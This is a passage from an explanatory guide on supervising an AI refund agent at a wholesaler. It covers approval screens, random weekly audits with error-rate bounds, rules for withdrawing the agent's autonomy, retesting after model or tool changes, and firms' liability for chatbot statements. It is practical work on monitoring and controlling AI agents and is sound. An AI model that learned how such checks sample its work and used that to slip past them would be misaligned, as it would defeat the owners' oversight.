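The approval screen should state the consequence in plain words, such as "this pays £146 to the card used for the order, and the firm has already refunded £146 on it". Rejecting a proposal should take no more clicks than approving it. For the most expensive class, staff should reach their own decision before they see the agent's, and phone the customer on the number already on file before paying a different account. Koch and Wellbrock add that an employee who must review the agent's work needs time, evidence and the authority to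 reject it; otherwise, the employee is there only to take the blame. They also warn that if staff rarely overrule the agent, it may be because the agent is very good or because staff have stopped checking.

### Checking the agent after launch

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no test before launch can cover everything an agent might do, so people have to supervise it while it works. This is less of a problem for a narrow workflow with caps, but customers, products and fraud will still change.

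Once the agent pays ordinary refunds alone, the owner can draw five of them at random each week and grade them in full, which takes less than an hour. If the owner finds no errors in a quarter, the 65 checked refunds give an upper bound of 4.5% on the error rate. If the agent hasn't changed since shadow mode, the owner can add the 54 earlier cases under £100, which lowers the bound to 2.5% for all 119. The owner should draw each sample after the week has ended, from a complete list of the agent's payments. Staff can also check refunds that look odd, but those don't count towards the bound.

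Random checks find frequent failures sooner than rare ones. If the agent starts to fail on 20% of refunds, five checks a week have a 67% chance of catching a failure in the first week and an 89% chance within two. If the rate rises only to 5%, the chance is 23% a week, and finding the first failure would take about a month on average. The owner should therefore also watch figures that cover every case, such as the total paid each week, the number of hand-overs and the number of customers who write again after a reply. These figures don't measure failure directly, but a sudden change in one is a reason to investigate.

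Staff should keep handling some ordinary refunds themselves, so that they still know how if the wholesaler has to switch the agent off in December. Dissanayake and colleagues recall an old warning that people who no longer do the routine work lose the experience they need to step in when automation fails.

### Withdrawing autonomy and retesting

The owner should write the rules for withdrawing autonomy before launch, for the same reason as the definition of failure. The wholesaler could use these:

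- After one critical failure, the agent stops making payments at once, in every class.
- After one serious failure in the random checks, the owner grades all of that week's refunds to see whether it was part of a pattern.
- After a second serious failure in the same quarter, that class goes back to approval.
- If the weekly total reaches the cap, staff handle the remaining refunds and the owner looks for the cause.

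The rule about a second failure can miss a bad agent or restrict a good one. If the agent's true rate of serious failures is 5%, there's an 84% chance that 65 checks will find two or more. If the rate is 1%, the chance is 14%, so a good agent would lose its autonomy about once every seven quarters. That's acceptable, since approval takes only staff time. Anyone on the staff should be able to switch the agent to drafting, but only the owner should be able to switch it back.

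Returning a class to the agent takes a new count of clean cases, collected after the repair.

Changes that have nothing to do with a failure can also make the evidence out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie write that a claim about reliability needs results from the exact set-up in use. When a firm changes a prompt, policy, model or tool, it should record the change and retest whatever the change affects. In practice, this could mean:

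| Change | What to retest | What the agent may do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | All saved cases, then fresh live cases | Pay only with approval |
| A new time limit in the policy | Saved and live cases that depend on the date | Pass those claims to staff |
| A new payment tool | Time-outs, duplicates and blocked cards, in a safe copy | Draft only |
| New wording in replies | A sample of replies | Continue as before |

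A new model requires the most retesting because it can affect every step. A better score on public benchmarks doesn't guarantee that the agent will still work. Pan and colleagues found that newer models sometimes broke agents that had worked well, and one team had to keep the old models running alongside the new ones. The wholesaler can also run both versions for a few weeks, with the old one paying refunds while the new one processes the same requests in shadow mode. This avoids a gap in service, provided that the supplier keeps the old version available. The owner should ask the supplier for a fixed model version and advance notice of changes. Running ten saved cases every Monday would help reveal unannounced changes.

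### Who is liable

The firm is generally responsible for what its agent tells customers. The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying a ticket. The airline refused to pay because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot, which the tribunal took as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. This was a small-claims case in one Canadian province, so it doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

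The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) likewise says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that, under consumer law, a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. It tells firms to test their agents, have someone with suitable experience review them regularly, fix problems quickly, and tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. Firms that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

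Most of the wholesaler's customers are businesses, so its contracts matter more than consumer law, but consumer law applies to any sales to private individuals. The CMA uses refunds as one of its examples and reminds firms that customers have legal rights beyond the firms' own terms. An agent could therefore follow the one-page policy and still break the law, so the owner should have the policy checked before testing the agent against it.
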